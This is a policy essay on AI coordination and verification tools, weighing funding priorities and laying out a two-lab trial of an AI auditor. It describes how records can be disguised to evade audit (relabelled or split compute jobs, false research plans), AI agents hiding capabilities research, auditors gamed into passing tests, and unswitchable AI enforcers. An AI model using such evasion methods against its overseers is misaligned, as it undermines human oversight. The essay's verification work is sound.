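Forethought calls its proposals "defense-favoured" because it wants carefully run projects that choose the versions of coordination technology least open to abuse, rather than faster progress on the technology in general. It argues that the benefits are very large and that society may need some of these tools to get through the development of advanced AI safely. The tools would also help everyone else coordinate against cartels and coups. Because the technology is so useful, someone will almost certainly build it. Careful developers probably can't prevent this, but they can influence which versions come first and how widely people can use them.

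*AI tools for existential security* adds that a developer acting alone can usually speed up a helpful application, but delaying a harmful one may require many others to agree. A general ban on coordination tools therefore looks unrealistic.

The argument that someone will build the tools anyway is strong for negotiation and matchmaking tools, because companies will pay for them. It is much weaker for confidential auditors, which have few paying customers, so a charity that funds one could create a risk that would otherwise have come much later. But an auditor that answers a few fixed questions is less useful to a cartel than a general negotiator. The best projects to fund are therefore probably narrow tools that the market would neglect.

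Forethought expects that speeding up some versions of these coordination tools will do more good than harm, but it isn't confident which ones and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. It sees little potential for misuse in transparent tools that help groups make decisions, or in widely available systems that look for weaknesses in an institution's rules. If only a few people had such a system, they could exploit those weaknesses before anyone fixed them.

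### Questions to ask about a particular tool

A tool that helps two teams in one company settle a dispute can do badly on several of these questions and still be worth using. But doing badly on the second or the last should be enough to reject a tool that acts as an auditor or enforcer between rival states.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains it? | Each side supplies a model, or both approve a mixed panel before talks begin | One company trains the mediator and one side's delegate |
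| Who can inspect it? | Both sides can test the exact system, including its instructions and the data it receives, in every language they will use | Outsiders can see only the model, or only the developer's own test results |
| What can it disclose? | Answers to a published list of questions, with a log for regulators | It passes on prices or product plans, or it hides that a deal exists |
| Who is left out? | Other affected countries can see the terms, and weaker parties get equally good delegates | The people who bear the costs don't know about the deal |
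| How can a party leave? | It gives notice, keeps to the limits until the notice ends, and loses no more than an agreed deposit | A party can leave overnight with a head start, or nobody can switch the system off |

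## Choosing what to build and test first

Someone who has ruled out the most dangerous coordination tools still has to choose among the rest and work out how to get them sooner. *AI tools for existential security* describes four ways to get an AI application sooner, and all four apply to an AI auditor.

### Making a tool arrive sooner

Developers can collect the data and build the tests that a model needs to learn to audit research records. AI improves quickly at tasks that a computer can score, so AI auditors could train on a few thousand sets of records, some honest and some with disguised violations. Part of the collection would have to stay secret.

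Developers can also improve scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes one test in which an AI auditor looked for faults in short programs. It flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs when it read each program once, and 30% when it read each one eight times. With eight readings, it also flagged 16% of the correct programs. The next generation of models may make such improvements obsolete, but the improvements are still worth having if they come at a critical time.

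Computing power matters more as AI does more of the research, because whoever allocates it decides which tools advance. Audits also use a lot of computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, paid for the processing. An auditor that depends on such payments could lose its budget just as it finds a problem.

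Finally, people can remove barriers that have little to do with AI, such as a lack of trust in whoever runs the tool. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, since companies now test their own systems or choose who does. California has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028, which may be too late if the peak comes that year.

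*AI tools for existential security* argues that even a small speed-up can matter, because it may reverse the order in which a helpful capability and a dangerous one arrive. Suppose AI agents will be able to hide capabilities research from any existing auditor in 10 months, and better auditors will be able to detect it in 12. A lab could then cheat undetected for two months. Developing the better auditor three months sooner would prevent this. If the auditor were instead a year behind, the same speed-up would only shorten the dangerous period to nine months. And if work on the auditor also taught other models to hide better, both capabilities could arrive sooner by the same amount, leaving the dangerous period just as long.

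### Which projects to put first

Forethought orders its proposed tools roughly by how achievable they are with current technology, starting with AI that helps groups make decisions and ending with confidential monitoring. That order would suit a company looking for a product, but a funder also has to ask which tools others would build without its money.

The order below gives most weight to that question. The adoption lags are rough guesses and assume that the tool already works.

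| Project, highest priority first | Obstacle it addresses | Technical readiness | Adoption lag | Main danger | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI auditors on planted violations | Verification and private information | Parts exist, reliability unknown | Under a year between labs in one country, several years between rival states | False assurance | Governments and charities |
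| Sealed records and network taps | Verification | Early prototypes | 2–5 years | Hidden flaws in the equipment | Governments |
| Forecasts of what a slowdown would change | Disagreement about the risk | Good on short-term questions, weaker on conditional ones | About a year | Complacency after a wrong forecast | Charities |
| AI help for officials preparing their own side's position | Difficulty finding terms | Ready | Months | The developer's bias | Ministries, from existing budgets |
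| AI delegates and mediators for rivals | Difficulty finding terms | Works in experiments, not secure | 1–3 years | Lopsided deals and price-fixing | Companies |
| AI arbitrators that control deposits | Inability to commit | Basic versions only | Several years | Wrongful penalties | Companies, for commercial disputes |
| AI enforcers that governments can't switch off | Inability to commit | Not ready | Unknown | Loss of control | Nobody should |

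Trials of AI auditors come first, even though the auditors are far from ready, because testing can start before the software is finished. AI help for officials ranks lower only because a ministry can start using it now without a grant.

Funders who think a lack of political will is the main obstacle should fund forecasts before auditors, because an auditor is useful only once there is an agreement to check.

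A lab should begin by recording what each computing job is for, because an auditor can't check a total without the records behind it. It can then make some old records available for a trial audit. A government should decide which promises it would want to check and remove the legal obstacles to checking them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification sooner than technology does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that the highest level of assurance will probably need government involvement, partly because auditors would need access to national security information. A funder can pay people to try to fool the auditor, since neither the labs nor the auditor's developer has much reason to hire skilled people to do this.

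### Who is paying for this work

IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification, even on optimistic counts. Interest is somewhat wider. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access.

One of the more relevant programmes is *Scaling Trust*, run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has nearly £50 million for work on AI agents that can coordinate securely. In its Arena, a physical site in Britain, agents will run small businesses while rival teams earn rewards for exposing the agents' weaknesses. ARIA also funds open-source negotiation and reporting tools. It planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

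Charitable money is less dependable. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. Less than three weeks after applications closed in February 2026, the funder said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

Other programmes fund early versions. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000–50,000 for 12 weeks of work on coordination and reasoning tools. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closed in October 2026, typically offers $30,000–100,000. It covers ways to inform assessors without leaking labs' secrets, but grants in that area are smaller than in most others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* supports negotiation tools that companies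 are unlikely to build, and encourages applicants to compare them with what people achieve unaided.

None of these small grants would buy realistic test equipment. IFP estimates that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that an ideal test cluster can cost tens of millions. It proposes that industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lead a consortium to share such equipment. Teams would make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team had broken one.

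Fist, Khan and colleagues also recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the American research agencies DARPA and the NSF fund verification, because it is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. They cite Project Vela, which DARPA's predecessor ran to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. The two agencies' AI Forge programme, which the NSF describes as a forum for university-led research, covers national security uses of AI more broadly.

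### A trial with two labs

Two labs could test an auditor without waiting for a consortium. They could write a mock pacing pledge that caps the computing power each may use for capabilities research per week, and apply it only to last year's records, so that neither has to slow down. That should reduce the antitrust risk, though lawyers would still have to check what the labs may share.

1. Each lab prepares 50 case files. Each file contains one week's computing logs, code and research plans.
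2. A team that knows the lab's systems plants violations in 40 of the 100 files. It might relabel a large training job as customer service, split it into hundreds of small jobs or write a false research plan. The team earns a bonus for every violation that the auditor misses.
3. Other staff check that the remaining 60 files really are honest. Dong found genuine defects in items that were supposed to be clean, so an auditor can seem to raise a false alarm when it is right.
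4. An AI auditor from a third developer reads every file on an isolated computer and answers "within the cap", "over the cap" or "unsure". Its operators don't know which files contain violations, and an "unsure" counts as a miss.
5. Human auditors judge the same files, so that the labs can see whether AI adds anything. The auditors that companies have to hire by 31 December under the White House accord could do this.

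Simple software should check the files first. In another of Dong's tests, a program that compared reported numbers with their sources caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own records. It caught none of the 25 whose records were false but consistent, while an AI auditor flagged 23 of them. A lab that broke its pledge would probably make its records consistent, so the AI auditor would be most useful for catching labs that cheat carefully.

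### Reading the results

Suppose the labs begin with only 20 planted violations and the auditor catches 15, or 75%. Luck could have helped, so they need a range of plausible detection rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. If p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

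Here that gives (0.846 ± 0.213)/1.192, or about 53% to 89%. The deal in the illustrative race model needed a detection rate of about 54%. The lower end is just below that, so the labs need more trials. They should start again with a larger number of trials, fixed in advance, rather than keep adding trials until the result looks good, because checking repeatedly makes it more likely that they will get a good result by chance.

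| Violations planted | Caught | 95% interval | Lower end above 54%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53–89% | No |
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% | Yes |
| 40 | 28 | 55–82% | Yes, just |
| 40 | 30 | 60–86% | Yes |

The design uses 40 planted violations because an auditor that catches 75% of violations on average would probably fail a test with only 20. It would need to catch 16 of the 20, and its chance of doing so is 41%. With 40, it would need to catch 28, and its chance of passing rises to 82%.

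The formula assumes that every violation is a separate test. Suppose instead that the team used eight tricks five times each, and the auditor always missed two of the tricks. It would still catch 30 of 40 violations and pass comfortably, but the total wouldn't reveal either weakness. The labs therefore also need a result for each trick.

The trial should measure false alarms separately. If the auditor wrongly flags 2 of the 60 honest files, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 1% to 11%. Two honest labs audited every week could together face from one to 12 false accusations a year. Developers can often reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations, or the reverse. When Dong reworded an auditor's task to focus on one step of a scientific program, the share of correct programs it wrongly flagged fell from 69% to 36%, but the share of faulty programs it caught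 also fell, from 88% to 73%. The labs should settle the auditor's instructions before the trial and publish the rates of false alarms and missed violations together.

Leaks are harder to notice, since even a "yes" or "no" can reveal a secret. To measure them, the planting team could write two versions of each of 40 extra files, differing only in an invented secret, such as the name of a training method. For each file, the team would toss a coin to choose which version the auditor reads. People playing the rival lab would see only the auditor's answers and guess which version it had read. By guessing blindly, they would be right about 20 times. If they were right 27 times or more, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, the labs should assume that the auditor leaks.

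Even an auditor with a perfect score could miss important work, because some of it needs little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips. The trial would show whether an auditor can check large, declared projects. That ability is enough to support some pledges but not a ban on a type of research.

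### Signs that a project is failing

The labs should stop the trial at once if a real secret appears in a report. Other failures would emerge more slowly. The auditor might get better at catching old tricks but not new ones, which would suggest that its developers are training it to pass the test. It might also answer "unsure" more often because a lab has begun to withhold records. An auditor that can't decide on a third of the files is unlikely to support a real pledge, however accurate it is on the rest.

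A project can also fail even if its software works. If, six months into a trial, nobody with authority at either lab will say what a good result would change, the labs are probably taking part for appearances. A forecasting project has the same problem if officials read every forecast but never say what forecast would change their policy. If people accept an AI mediator's proposals but soon want to renegotiate, the mediator may be persuading them rather than finding good terms. And if a tool's main users are capabilities researchers, its funder may be speeding up the race.

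### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

The simplest alternative is diplomacy, and an obvious first step is to define the terms that the US-China incident channel leaves undefined. IFP wants the American government to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. If the governments won't even discuss these steps, a better auditor probably won't get them to agree.

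Regulation can also use methods that already work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now. Scher points out that US regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and that the US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A country could adopt both practices for its own labs without needing a rival's trust.

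Regulators need money for better tests. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says regulators have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to look for the right risks. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help with this. Better tests would be useful even if labs and countries never reached a deal.

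Safety research also lowers the required tax, so it doesn't depend on rivals accepting a higher one. Outside researchers can get funding for it. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each get up to $165,000 for a year through an alignment fund led by the UK AI Security Institute.

*AI tools for existential security* argues that work on AI applications lets people direct much more AI labour than ordinary technical research does, and that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas people in political work often compete for a few positions of influence. It suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications. That figure covers automated safety research as well as coordination tools, so it doesn't imply that 30% should work on coordination.

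The best choice depends partly on what someone has to offer. An extra $10 million would add less than 5% to the estimated $220 million that Anthropic spent on safety computing in one quarter. At $250,000 a person, the same money would pay 40 verification specialists for a year, nearly doubling the number IFP counted in the field, if that many suitable people exist. So a donor can probably change more by funding auditor trials than by funding safety computing. An experienced alignment researcher would lose the benefit of years of expertise by switching fields. A diplomat who can get the two governments to define an AI incident should do that first.
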